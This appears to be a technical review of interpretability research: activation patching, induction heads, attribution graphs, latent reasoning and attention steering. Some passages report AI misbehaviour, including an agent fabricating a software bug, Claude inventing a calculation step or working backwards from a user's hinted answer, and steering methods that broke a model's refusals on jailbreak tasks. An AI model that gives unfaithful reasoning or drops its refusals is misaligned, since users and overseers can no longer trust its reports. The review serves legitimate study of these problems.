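*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic invited, includes a response by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. He points out that removing the direction for "fictional" may just stop the model from writing such words, and that the trace then continues differently without them. The changed text, rather than any silent recognition, might therefore cause the effect.

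Nanda finds the evidence for an internal working memory compelling, and his team reproduced several of the results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The rhyme-planning and arithmetic experiments failed on Qwen, perhaps because of mistakes or because the model is weaker. On two-step facts, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so that test did not show a separate intermediate step in Qwen. Nanda expects the lens to be good at suggesting hypotheses but less good at confirming them, and he expects many false positives. The lens also misses concepts that have no single-token name. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space.

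Training a model to write certain things when asked can change how it behaves even when no one asks. Gurnee and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. They then tested the model, without asking for reflections, on 27 transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 word directions related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, so most of the improvement depended on those directions.

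### Models that reason without text

At each reasoning step, a latent reasoning model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input instead of converting it into a word. The information passed between steps is no longer limited to what text can carry, but there is also no written trace for people to read.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) studied two such designs, Coconut and CODI, in small models with six latent tokens each. They first checked whether the models needed those tokens by making them answer early. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent tokens. Models that reasoned in text needed between 47 and 98 percent of their written reasoning to reach a stable answer.

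This weakens an earlier explanation of Coconut's success, that its latent tokens search many paths in parallel. On one of the puzzle sets, a GPT-2 version of Coconut scored 98 percent, compared with 76 percent for a model trained to answer directly. But when Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained single models that could answer in either mode, Coconut's advantage disappeared. The gain came from training on worked solutions rather than from the extra computation when answering.

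Arithmetic problems did require some latent tokens, so the team tried to read them. They converted each hidden state into its ten most likely words and searched backwards from the answer for the numbers in a known solution. One question asked how long someone spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The hidden states yielded 30, then 40, then 70. When the models answered correctly, the search found a complete solution in up to 65 to 93 percent of cases.

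With ten candidates at every position, some small numbers will match by chance. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method guards against this by changing the question and checking that the decoded numbers change accordingly. For example, if there were 4 crosswords, the 30 should become 40. This method works without a known solution, and it verified a trace for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. Failing to find a readable trace therefore suggests that the answer may be wrong.

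Both designs learned from written solutions, which is a strong reason to expect these models to be readable. Coconut's training replaces written steps one at a time with latent tokens, and CODI's training aligns the latent model with one that reasons in text. Nanda warns that long training on latent reasoning could move a model's representations away from directions that correspond to human words, and methods that translate hidden states into vocabulary might then stop working.

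## Patching and tracing the computation behind attention and reasoning

Researchers can change parts of the network and measure the effect on the output to find out which parts produce the information that a probe detects and which parts use it.

### Patching a single head

Take the text "Aunt Sally came in. Then Aunt", which a model will probably continue with "Sally". A second text has "Polly" in place of "Sally" and is otherwise identical. Before the final softmax, the model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Suppose the logit for "Sally" is 4 points above the one for "Polly" in the first text and 4 points below it in the second. Activation patching then takes three steps:

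1. Run the model on the Sally text and save one attention head's output at the last token.
2. Run the model on the Polly text, but replace the same head's output at the last token with the saved one.
3. Measure the difference between the two logits again.

If the difference moves from −4 to 2, the patch recovers 6 of the 8 points, or 75 percent, so this head carries most of the information about which name comes next. The researcher can instead ablate the head by setting its output to zero in the Sally text. If the difference falls from 4 to 1, the model was relying on the head.

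Patching detects only components that behave differently in the two texts. A head that records "the previous word was Aunt" does the same thing in both, so patching it changes nothing, even if the model could not complete either text without it. To find that head, the researcher needs a different pair, such as two texts that begin with "Aunt Sally" and "Uncle Sally". Choosing a pair is harder for reasoning traces, because a run with a trace differs from a run without one in many ways at once.

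### Induction heads

The head that copies "Sally" is an induction head. Such heads continue a pattern of the form A B ... A with B. Elhage and colleagues described them in two-layer transformers, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed them into larger models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). The mechanism needs two heads in different layers:

1. At every token, a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and copies its identity into the current token's residual stream. The position of "Sally" now also contains the information "preceded by Aunt".
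2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head forms a query that matches positions preceded by "Aunt". The key at "Sally" fits, so the head attends there.
3. The head's value and output matrices copy "Sally", which makes it more likely as the next token.

Several kinds of evidence support this account. On a random string of tokens repeated twice, which has no familiar phrases for the model to rely on, the induction head attends from each token to the one that followed its earlier occurrence. In small models without feed-forward networks, Elhage and colleagues could read the connection between the two heads directly from the weight matrices. Olsson and colleagues found that ablating induction heads in small models of this type greatly reduced the models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text.

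They then changed the architecture so that each token's key also contained information from the token before it, which makes the first head unnecessary. During training, one-layer models with this change suddenly got better at using earlier text. Ordinary one-layer models cannot form induction heads and never show this sudden improvement.

A plot of the induction head alone would show a line from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" but not the earlier head's contribution. The attention pattern is accurate here, but explaining it required the weights and the interventions. The evidence is weaker for large models with feed-forward networks, where Olsson and colleagues relied mostly on correlations.

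### Why ablation can mislead

Suppose an induction head adds 3 points to the logit difference and a researcher ablates it. If a later head then adds 2 more points than before, the difference falls by only 1 point, and the first head looks far less important than it was.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues named this compensation after the monster that regrew its heads. When they ablated a single attention layer of a 7-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts, a later attention layer often made up for part of the lost effect. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also compensated by lowering it less. The effect appeared even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups.

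Compensation is harder to detect than ordinary redundancy, in which two heads do the same job all the time. A backup head may contribute almost nothing until another head is disabled, so observing the intact model would not reveal it. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small. When they ablated the heads that copy "Mary" to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", other heads began to copy it. To account for such compensation, researchers can measure a head's direct contribution to the logits as well as the total change after its removal.

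Ablation can also exaggerate a head's importance. A head may add nearly the same vector to the residual stream on every text, plus a small part that depends on the words. Later layers have adapted to the constant part during training. Setting the output to zero removes both parts, and the model may break down even though the word-dependent part hardly mattered. Replacing the output with its average keeps the constant part, and replacing it with the head's output from another real text keeps the variation as well. But even a real activation can be unnatural when the rest of the network is processing a different text. Either problem could have affected the experiment that ablated 512 receiver heads.

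### Attribution graphs and the sum 36 + 59

Patching tests components that the researcher has already chosen, and it does not say what they represent. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed attribution graphs, in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), to map the main routes from a prompt to the next token:

1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers. It does so with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any token. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.
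2. For one prompt, substitute the transcoder for the feed-forward layers and add correction terms for its errors. Hold the attention weights and the normalisation fixed at their values from the original run.
3. Calculate how strongly each feature affects each later one. With attention fixed, these effects are linear, so each link is the feature's activity multiplied by a constant.
4. Keep the strongest links, group similar features, and test the resulting graph by suppressing or boosting features in the original model.

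Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). For the sum 36 + 59, the graph contained two parallel paths. One estimated the result at about 92. The other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the result ends in 5. The model wrote 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and the 1 carries over. This explanation does not match the graph, but it is not a reasoning trace either. The model wrote it after the answer, so the answer could not have depended on it. The model probably learned to describe addition from human text and separately learned to add by predicting the results of sums.

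### Explaining where a head attends

Because the method holds attention weights fixed, a graph can show that information about "Sally" moved to the last token, but not why the head attended to "Sally". Most of an induction head's computation is determining where to attend. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to an image-generating model and also leaves the causes of the attention weights for later work, as a separate, harder problem.

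Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic addressed it in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). A head's score for a pair of tokens is the dot product of a query and a key, and both are linear functions of the residual stream. If the residual stream at each token is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σₐ Σ_b xₐ · y_b · I(a, b)

Here xₐ is the activity of feature a at the token that attends, y_b is the activity of feature b at the token that receives attention, and I(a, b) is a constant that depends on the head's query and key matrices. Suppose a feature for "Aunt" has an activity of 2 at the second "Aunt", a feature for "preceded by Aunt" has an activity of 1.5 at "Sally", and I(a, b) for this pair is 2. The pair then contributes 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6 to the attention score. If all other pairs together contribute 1, this pair accounts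 for six sevenths of the score.

The method also works on choices that depend on meaning. In a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues found that attention heads attended to the correct option because features marking an option as correct interacted with features that are active when the model has to choose an answer.

Breaking an attention score into pairs of features can still leave a lot to interpret, since 100 active features at each of two tokens make 10,000 pairs. The softmax compares scores across positions, so a pair that adds 6 points to the score at every position has no effect on the attention weights. Several heads may also carry the same information, so Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributes to a link in the graph.

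*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) presents a newer way to find the interacting parts without training probes or sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations down into features). Skipping this training avoids errors that an imperfect set of features would introduce.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead breaks down the query and key matrices themselves. In one example, it explains attention in layer 2 to an opening "<". Four parts of the key matrix are active at that bracket, and two of them also respond to other opening delimiters, such as "(" and quotation marks. Two parts of the query matrix are active at a later token, partly because attention in layer 1 has already moved information about a closing angle bracket to that token. The explanation therefore involves two attention layers in sequence, like the explanation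 of induction heads.

### Models trained to be easier to trace

Researchers can also train a model so that it has fewer connections to explain. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), extra training gave GPT-2 sparse attention, in which many attention weights are exactly zero. Accounting for 90 percent of the measured influence between features took on average 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model. Computing one attribution graph took several minutes instead of several hours, because the program could skip the zero weights, which carry no information.

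In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small transformers whose weights are nearly all zero. At the same level of prediction error, the circuits for simple tasks were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary models. One circuit closes a string in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. An early neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. As with induction heads, researchers can understand both the attention pattern and the mechanism behind it.

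Sparse weights make training much less efficient, and Gao and colleagues describe scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as an open challenge. Even if a sparse model solves a task with a simple circuit, an ordinary model may solve it differently.

### A faithful trace, an invented step and a worked-back answer

Researchers can also use attribution graphs to check whether a written reasoning step matches the computation that produced it. Lindsey and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku on three similar problems in which the model had to multiply a number by 5 and round down.

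In the first problem, the number was the square root of 0.64. The model wrote that this is 0.8. The graph showed that the model computed this from the 64 in the question, so the trace matched the computation.

In the second case, the number was the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot easily calculate. It wrote a value as if it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, so the model had made up the step.

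The third problem used the same cosine, but the user added that they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine is 0.8. In the graph, this value came from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5, since 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The model had worked backwards from the suggested answer.

Reading alone might not expose the third trace. If the angle is in radians, the cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 looks like acceptable rounding. But 5 × 0.755 is about 3.8, which rounds down to 3, so the trace reaches the user's answer only because it rounded the cosine to 0.8.

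These cases show that all three things happen, but not how often, because the researchers chose a few short prompts for one model. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Hint tests, by contrast, can cover thousands of answers but do not examine the computation behind any of them.

### Patching activations from a trace

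A token halfway through a reasoning trace has no corresponding token in a run where the model answers at once, whereas every token in the Sally example has one in the other text. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, dealt with this by copying activations from every token of the trace to a single position, just after "The answer is" in the run without a trace.

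The experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small ordinary model with 336 attention heads, and 32 arithmetic word problems from the SVAMP dataset. One prompt included an example with worked steps, and the other included an example with only the answer. The team first copied one head's output at a time, but no single head had a meaningful effect. So they grouped the trace's tokens by part of speech, chose the three heads that worked best for each group, and patched all the chosen heads together.

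They measured the result using Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL divergence that ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 0.693. They also measured the margin, which is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit of any other token. The table shows how much of the difference in margin between the two runs the patch recovered.

| Source of the patched activations | Divergence from the run with a trace | Margin recovered |
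|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.387 | 0% |
| Trace for the same question | 0.242 | 17.8% |
| Trace for a different question | 0.259 | 9.6% |

Dura and colleagues conclude that activations from a trace causally contribute to the answer, and that part of what they carry is reusable across questions. Most of it seems to be reusable, since activations from a different question's trace achieved 88 percent of the drop in divergence even though they cannot contain this question's answer. They may carry something as simple as the format of the expected answer. The main evidence that activations also carry information about the particular question is the extra 8 points of recovered margin.

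Even these estimates may be too high, because the team chose the best heads for each problem and then measured the patch on the same problem. Patching in random activations did not produce the same improvement, but this control tried only one random vector per head. The main experiment could choose among several parts of speech for each head, so it had more chances to find a patch that worked.

The team also ablated the chosen heads. The table gives accuracy in percent for the heads they selected by divergence.

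| Heads ablated | With a trace | Direct answer | Bare sum, such as 14 + 312 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 31.3 | 34.4 |
| Chosen with real activations | 0 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Chosen with random activations | 12.5 | 6.3 | 18.8 |
| Picked at random | 37.5 | 15.6 | 34.4 |

Ablating the heads the method chose cut accuracy from 65.6 percent to zero, while ablating randomly picked heads did much less damage. But ablating heads chosen with random activations cut accuracy almost as far, to 12.5 percent. With 32 problems, the difference is four correct answers, which could easily be chance. The method may therefore have found heads that are sensitive to any disturbance.

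Ablating the chosen heads also damaged the model's performance on bare sums, so the heads are not specific to written reasoning. Some of the failures had little to do with reasoning: the model left out the phrase "The answer is" or confused the worked example with the question. Dura and colleagues therefore describe the heads as overlapping mechanisms that support reasoning, and do not claim to have isolated a reasoning circuit.

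### Do failed traces contain the right answer?

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, copied the whole residual stream vector at one layer instead of the output of one head. They used 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6 percent of them with a trace and 8.7 percent when prompted to give just the number. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 89.2 and 19.8 percent.

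The team took the vector at each token of a trace, copied it to the last position of the prompt that forbids steps, and let the model continue for up to 400 tokens. They did this at about half of the layers. At least one patch led to the right answer on 99.5 percent of the problems with Llama and 99.7 percent with Qwen. For Llama, at least one patch succeeded on 205 of the 211 problems where the model's own trace had failed.

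These figures are less impressive than they look, because a problem counts as solved if any one of its many patches succeeds. A trace of 150 tokens gives about 2,400 patches. To check whether the content of the vectors mattered, Mehrafarin and colleagues took successful patches and replaced each vector with a random one of the same length. The model still reached the right answer 20.7 percent of the time. Content clearly matters for any given patch, but with thousands of attempts per problem, random vectors might also solve most of the problems at least once. The team did not report how many problems random vectors would solve this way, or how often the model would succeed if it sampled many new traces.

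A patch can also succeed without containing the solution. In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45 percent more pears than bananas. In its trace, Llama calculated 145 percent of 200 as 29 and gave 229 as the total. When the team patched in the vector from the word "find", the model wrote a new solution, calculating 45 percent of 200 as 90 and getting 290 pears and 490 pieces of fruit in total. The patch may only have made the model show its steps despite the instruction, and the second attempt may have gone better by chance.

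The overall results for Llama fit this interpretation. The answer was right 62.5 percent of the time when a patch led the model to write a full solution, but only 10.8 percent of the time when the model gave just a number, little better than the 8.7 percent without any patch. Vectors from the first quarter of the trace worked best, even though most of the calculations come later. They succeeded 33.6 percent of the time, compared with 22.0 percent for the last quarter. Vectors from verbs succeeded 41.8 percent of the time, and those from numbers in a calculation only 13.2 percent.

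Some late states seem to contain an answer. When the model gave only a number after a patch from the last quarter, the patch succeeded 15.3 percent of the time. Patches from the last quarter also did best when the model had fewer than 25 tokens to write. Mehrafarin and colleagues distinguish early states, which need room for further reasoning, from late ones, which are close to the answer, but their title fits only the late ones. Patching is of little use for improving answers here, because letting the model write steps achieves the same thing without access to its internal states.

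### Tracing toy models with known steps

Researchers who use an artificial task know which steps a correct trace should contain. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer transformers on facts about 1,000 invented entities. Some learned to answer directly and others to write a trace first. The test questions combined facts about entities that had not appeared in any multi-step training question.

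The benefit of a trace depended on the task. Accuracy at finding the largest or smallest of three values was 96 percent with a trace and 91 percent without. For sorting three entities, accuracy was 92 percent with a trace and 18 percent without. For following a chain of two relations, such as a person's employer and then the employer's city, it was 100 percent with a trace and 0 percent without. Both kinds of model failed at finding the one entity that meets several conditions.

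Pengmei and colleagues then used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that restores hidden states one at a time in a corrupted run to find which ones bring back the right answer. In models that answered directly, the critical states were in layers 1 to 7. In models that wrote a trace, no state stood out on comparison or sorting tasks, but a clear sequence of critical states appeared in the middle and upper layers on tasks involving chains of relations.

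The team infers that training with traces leads a model to adopt a computation suited to each task. But comparing and sorting may lack critical states for a simpler reason. Once the values are in the trace, the model may be able to find what it needs in several places, so no single state is decisive. The team presents these results as heatmaps without numerical effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how strong the contrast is.

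The role of the trace also changed during training. At an intermediate stage, the models often gave the right answer after a wrong trace, especially on harder tasks. With more training, traces and answers became consistent. A trace that matches the answer in a finished model is therefore weak evidence of how the same model worked earlier in training.

### What it would cost to trace a long trace

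None of these experiments explains a complete trace of thousands of tokens. Dura and colleagues needed about 29.6 seconds to patch all heads for one token position in a half-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor. At that rate, patching a trace of 4,200 tokens, the average length in the experiments by Bogdan and colleagues, would take almost 35 hours.

An attribution graph explains the choice of a single token. Even at five minutes per graph, which is possible for a small model with sparse attention, computing 4,200 graphs would take about 15 days. Interpreting them would take longer. Anthropic said in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words, and that the graphs captured only part of the model's computation.

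In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues computed attribution graphs for the steps of a trace and trained a classifier to predict from the shape of each graph whether the step was correct. The graphs of wrong steps had recognisable patterns, though these differed between kinds of task. The team also corrected some of the model's errors by using the graphs to choose which features to suppress or boost. The classifier can flag a suspicious step without anyone reading the graph, but it does not show what the model was computing.

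For long traces, it would take less compute to start with resampling and then trace only the few tokens that turn out to matter. In the problem about the base-16 number, for example, resampling identified the sentence in which the model switched to calculating the decimal value. An attribution graph for the first words of that sentence could show what led the model to check its answer, with a tiny fraction of the compute needed to trace all 4,200 tokens.

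## Steering a model by changing its attention weights

Attention steering changes attention weights while a model generates text. A user might want more weight on an instruction the model keeps failing to follow, or on the one paragraph that matters in a long document. Most methods add a number c to the chosen tokens' attention scores before the softmax. Because the softmax takes the exponential of each score, this multiplies each chosen token's numerator by e^c.

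If the chosen tokens hold a share p of a head's attention, and M = e^c, their new share is

p′ = pM / (pM + 1 − p)

Suppose an instruction receives 10 percent of the attention and c is 1.61, so M is 5. The instruction's numerator rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the other tokens' numerators still add up to 0.9. The instruction's new share is 0.5/1.4, or about 36 percent, and every other token's weight falls by 29 percent. The same boost would raise a 1 percent share to only about 5 percent.

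### Four ways to boost part of a prompt

PASTA, a method from 2023, edits only selected heads. Researchers choose them by steering one head at a time on sample prompts and keeping the heads that help. In those heads, PASTA typically multiplies the weight of everything outside the instruction by 0.01 and rescales. This is the same as setting M = 100, so an instruction with 10 percent of the attention would end up with about 92 percent.

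*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) introduced SpotLight, which steers every head towards giving the instruction a target share T of its attention. If the instruction's current share p is below T, SpotLight sets the multiplier M to T/p. For example, if p is 10 percent and T is 30 percent, M is 3 and the new share is 25 percent. The new share falls short of T because the boost also increases the total that the softmax divides by. It always lies between T/(1 + T) and T.

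InstABoost, introduced in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025), multiplies attention to the instruction by the same factor M in every head. It differs most from SpotLight in heads that barely attend to the instruction. If a head gives the instruction 0.1 percent of its attention, InstABoost with M = 5 raises that share to 0.5 percent, while SpotLight with a target of 10 percent raises it to about 9 percent. Such a head may have an unrelated function, such as continuing a repeated phrase, and SpotLight is more likely to disrupt it.

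Spectral steering edits the keys instead of the scores. Fast attention software such as FlashAttention never stores the full matrix of weights, so methods that edit the weights need slower code. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, avoid this with a method called SEKA. In simplified form, it replaces each chosen token's key k with

k′ = k + gPk

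where the matrix P keeps only the part of the key that lies along certain directions, and g sets the strength. To find these directions, they compare the keys of the same words in prompts where the question makes those words relevant and in prompts where it doesn't. SEKA edits only the heads whose keys differ clearly between the two.

For example, if P keeps the first coordinate and g is 0.5, the key (2, 1) becomes (3, 1). Its dot product with the query (1, 1) rises from 3 to 4, but its dot product with the query (−1, 1) falls from −1 to −2. The edit's effect therefore depends on the attending token's query, whereas a constant boost changes the score in the same way for every query.

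### Gains and losses

Guardieiro and colleagues compared three of these methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows how often, in percent, the model followed the instruction. In the persona tasks it had to answer as if it wanted power or wealth, and in the jailbreak tasks it had to comply with harmful requests.

| Method | Persona | Emotion | Jailbreak | Question answering | Avoiding toxicity |
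|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 16.0 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| Instruction only | 86.0 | 69.3 | 0.0 | 62.5 | 64.0 |
| PASTA | 88.5 | 82.3 | 0.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| SpotLight | 79.0 | 92.7 | 2.5 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| InstABoost | 92.5 | 88.0 | 59.4 | 62.5 | 62.0 |

Compared with the instruction alone, InstABoost raised the score by 6.5 points on the persona tasks and 18.7 on the emotion tasks. It did not improve question answering, where the model needs knowledge that an instruction can't supply, and it made no clear difference to toxicity. The jailbreak tasks showed by far the largest gain, but adding a random steering vector to the model's hidden states also produced harmful answers 82.5 percent of the time. Changes unrelated to the instruction can evidently break this model's refusals, so the jailbreak result is weak evidence that attention to the instruction caused the gain.

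Strong boosts can also make a model ignore the question. When a model was told to sound sad and asked how to define art, SpotLight with a target of 20 percent produced a sad answer about art. At 40 percent, the model wrote only about being sad. InstABoost kept the answer relevant even at M = 19, although the fluency score fell from 2 to 1 on a scale of 0 to 2.

Venkateswaran and Contractor used a milder target of 10 percent and reported better results for SpotLight. They tested seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable instructions such as a minimum word count. The share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction rose for all seven, for example from 45 to 54 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. SpotLight also improved scores on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two of ten paragraphs. But for that test they highlighted the supporting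 facts, which the dataset identifies, and a user who doesn't already know where the answer is couldn't do that.

The largest gains came from prompts that contain an old fact and a new one, followed by a question about what is true now. When Li and colleagues highlighted the new fact, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 45.0 percent to 99.0 percent with SEKA and to 97.2 percent with PASTA. SEKA added 0.03 seconds to an average run of 0.55 seconds, while PASTA added 1.03 seconds and nearly doubled the memory needed for a batch of ten.

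### When boosting should help

To explain when boosting works, Guardieiro and colleagues model a network as a system of if-then rules. At each step, the model attends equally to every rule whose condition holds and adds the rule's conclusion to its set of facts. Suppose m of these rules come from the instruction and k from everything else. Boosting the instruction reduces the weight of each competing rule from 1/(m + k) to 1/(mM + k). Text that tries to override the instruction must therefore push harder by a factor of

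(mM + k) / (m + k)

With m = 2, k = 8 and M = 5, the factor is 1.8. With k = 98, it drops to 1.08, so a long context removes most of the benefit. Since k grows as the model writes, the theory predicts that a fixed boost gives less protection later in a long output.

The drawback comes from the same formula, because the competing rules include details the model needs to answer the question. In this theory, a fact counts as true only if its value reaches 2/3. If the scale of the values is 10, the boost lowers the value of a detail supported by one rule from 10/10 = 1 to 10/18 = 0.56. This is below the threshold, so the model may answer as if the detail were missing.

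The team tested the theory on a small model trained to apply such rules. With a larger boost, a disruptive phrase had to be repeated more times before the model lost a fact or failed to apply a rule. At M of about 12, accuracy on problems without the disruption fell only from 99.6 to 99.3 percent. These results support the theory in a setting close to its assumptions, but heads in a real model don't divide their attention equally among relevant rules. Guardieiro and colleagues also prove that SpotLight suppresses useful context when its target is high, but the proof assumes that the instruction's share of attention reaches the target, and that share stays below the target when SpotLight intervenes.

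### A boost to function words with no consistent benefit

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation instead of to an instruction. Average attention falls steeply with distance. In GPT-2, a token 80 places back receives 92 percent less attention than one 5 places back. Dangal and Shakya suspected that function words relay information over long distances, since these words are common enough to form a chain through most English text.

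Their method, Relay-Aware Attention, adds a bias of up to 2 to the score of every function word in every layer and head. With a bias of 2, M is 7.4. They measured average attention to function words 5 tokens back and found that it rose by 16 percent in OPT-1.3B and 24 percent in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Prediction did not improve consistently:

| Model | Random seeds | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
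| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant change (at best +0.33) |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | From +2.82 at 15 tokens to −1.53 at 40, near zero overall |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant change |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse, by up to 5.03 |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention largely describes what a model does without controlling it. The experiment is too weak to support such a broad claim. The models have at most 3.2 billion parameters and no training to follow instructions, and the LLaMA results rest on two seeds each. The largest harm in LLaMA-3.2-3B came from a bias of 0.1, which multiplies the numerators by only 1.1. An effect that is strongest at such a small bias could easily be noise. The outcome measure is also unclear, because the study uses "degradation" for both falling attention and worsening predictions.

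It is also uncertain how much attention moved. Dangal and Shakya checked the shift only at a distance of 5 tokens, although the relay idea concerns much longer distances. The increase they found is surprisingly small, since if function words held 10 percent of a head's attention, multiplying their numerators by 7.4 would raise their share to 45 percent. OPT's starting value in this check, 0.0113, also equals its average for all tokens at that distance, so the check may not have isolated function words.

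In one of two further experiments meant to support the conclusion, inserting commas between clauses harmed predictions less than inserting random content words did. Dangal and Shakya infer that function words help through what the network computes at their positions rather than through the attention they receive. But later tokens can use those computations only by attending to those positions. A more cautious reading is that the model already attends to function words enough. The random words were also inserted at random places, so position could explain part of the difference.

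The other experiment tested whether models could recall a name among three distractors. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B recalled it 84.0 percent of the time and LLaMA-3.2-1B 58.5 percent. Dangal and Shakya say this is the opposite of what falling attention would predict, but attention falls more steeply in the LLaMA model, which also did worse. Both models recalled names more often as the distance grew, which is better evidence for their view, although the spacing between the facts changed at the same time.

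### Weights, values and conflicting instructions

A token's influence through an attention head depends on its attention weight and its value vector. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) use both to handle prompts in which a user's request contradicts the developer's higher-priority instruction in the system message.

Suppose a model has a system instruction to answer in English, but the user asks for French. In one head, the system instruction has a weight of 0.1 and a value that adds 1 point per unit of weight to the score of an English word, so it contributes 0.1. The user's request has a weight of 0.4 and adds 3 points per unit to the score of a French word, so it contributes 1.2. Boosting the system instruction with M = 5 changes the weights to about 0.36 and 0.29. The system instruction now receives more attention than the user's request,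 but it adds only 0.36 to the English word's score, while the request adds 0.86 to the French word's.

The method, V-Steer, works in four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt once and find the most likely first token of the answer.
2. For each head, calculate how much each instruction directly contributes to that token's score.
3. Select the heads in which the user's request contributes more than the system instruction.
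4. In those heads, multiply the stored values of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's request by 0.25, then generate the answer.

In the example, the contributions become 0.35 and 0.30, which puts English ahead. Multiplying the attention weights by 3.5 and 0.25 would also put English ahead, because V-Steer rescales the values without changing their direction. The main difference is that attention weights must add up to one again after each edit, which changes every token's contribution. V-Steer changes only the contributions of the tokens it edits, and can make them larger than any attention weight could.

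On prompts with directly conflicting instructions, such as uppercase versus lowercase, unsteered Llama and Qwen models followed the system message less than 18 percent of the time. V-Steer raised this to between 70 and 92 percent. Zeng and colleagues tuned a form of attention steering with the same procedure, and it reached 58 to 79 percent. Changing attention weights alone therefore often works even when instructions conflict, but less reliably than V-Steer. Attention steering was also slower, taking 24.7 milliseconds per token, compared with 10.4 for V-Steer and 10.3 without steering.

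The choice of heads also matters. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of prompts, compliance was 83.5 percent after editing the heads V-Steer selected, 58.6 percent after editing a random half of all heads, and 5.4 percent after editing only the heads V-Steer rejected. Editing every head worked as well as editing the selected ones, but it produced repetitive, broken output 14 times as often, though still only 0.29 percent of the time.

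### Why some boosts work and others do not

The successful experiments boosted attention to a few tokens that the researchers knew to be important, such as an instruction or an updated fact, and measured whether the model used them. Dangal and Shakya boosted attention to a whole class of common words to try to improve predictions of ordinary text. Their models had already learned their attention patterns by predicting text, so a uniform bias was unlikely to improve those patterns. But when a user wants one instruction to override another, the model may not have learned that priority.

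Li and colleagues found a similar contrast within one task, in which models had to find an answer contained in one of 30 passages. Models usually do worst when that passage is in the middle. Highlighting roughly passages 5 to 25 greatly improved recall there, while highlighting all 30 slightly worsened it in some cases. Highlighting works by making some tokens stand out from the rest, so it does little when it covers nearly all of them.

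More attention to the right words does not always improve accuracy either. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) put the words of the correct answer in capitals within lowercase text. Attention to those words rose in every language model they tested that does not write a reasoning trace first, but accuracy did not reliably improve. Capitals also change the tokens, so this test does not isolate the effect of attention.

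Choosing which heads to edit matters most when the edit is crude. InstABoost works without this selection, probably because a constant boost barely affects heads that put little attention on the instruction. But when Li and colleagues replaced SEKA's learned directions with random ones and edited every head, Qwen3-4B scored 37.0 percent on a pronoun-changing task, compared with 90.5 percent without steering.

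### Attention steering as a reliable handle

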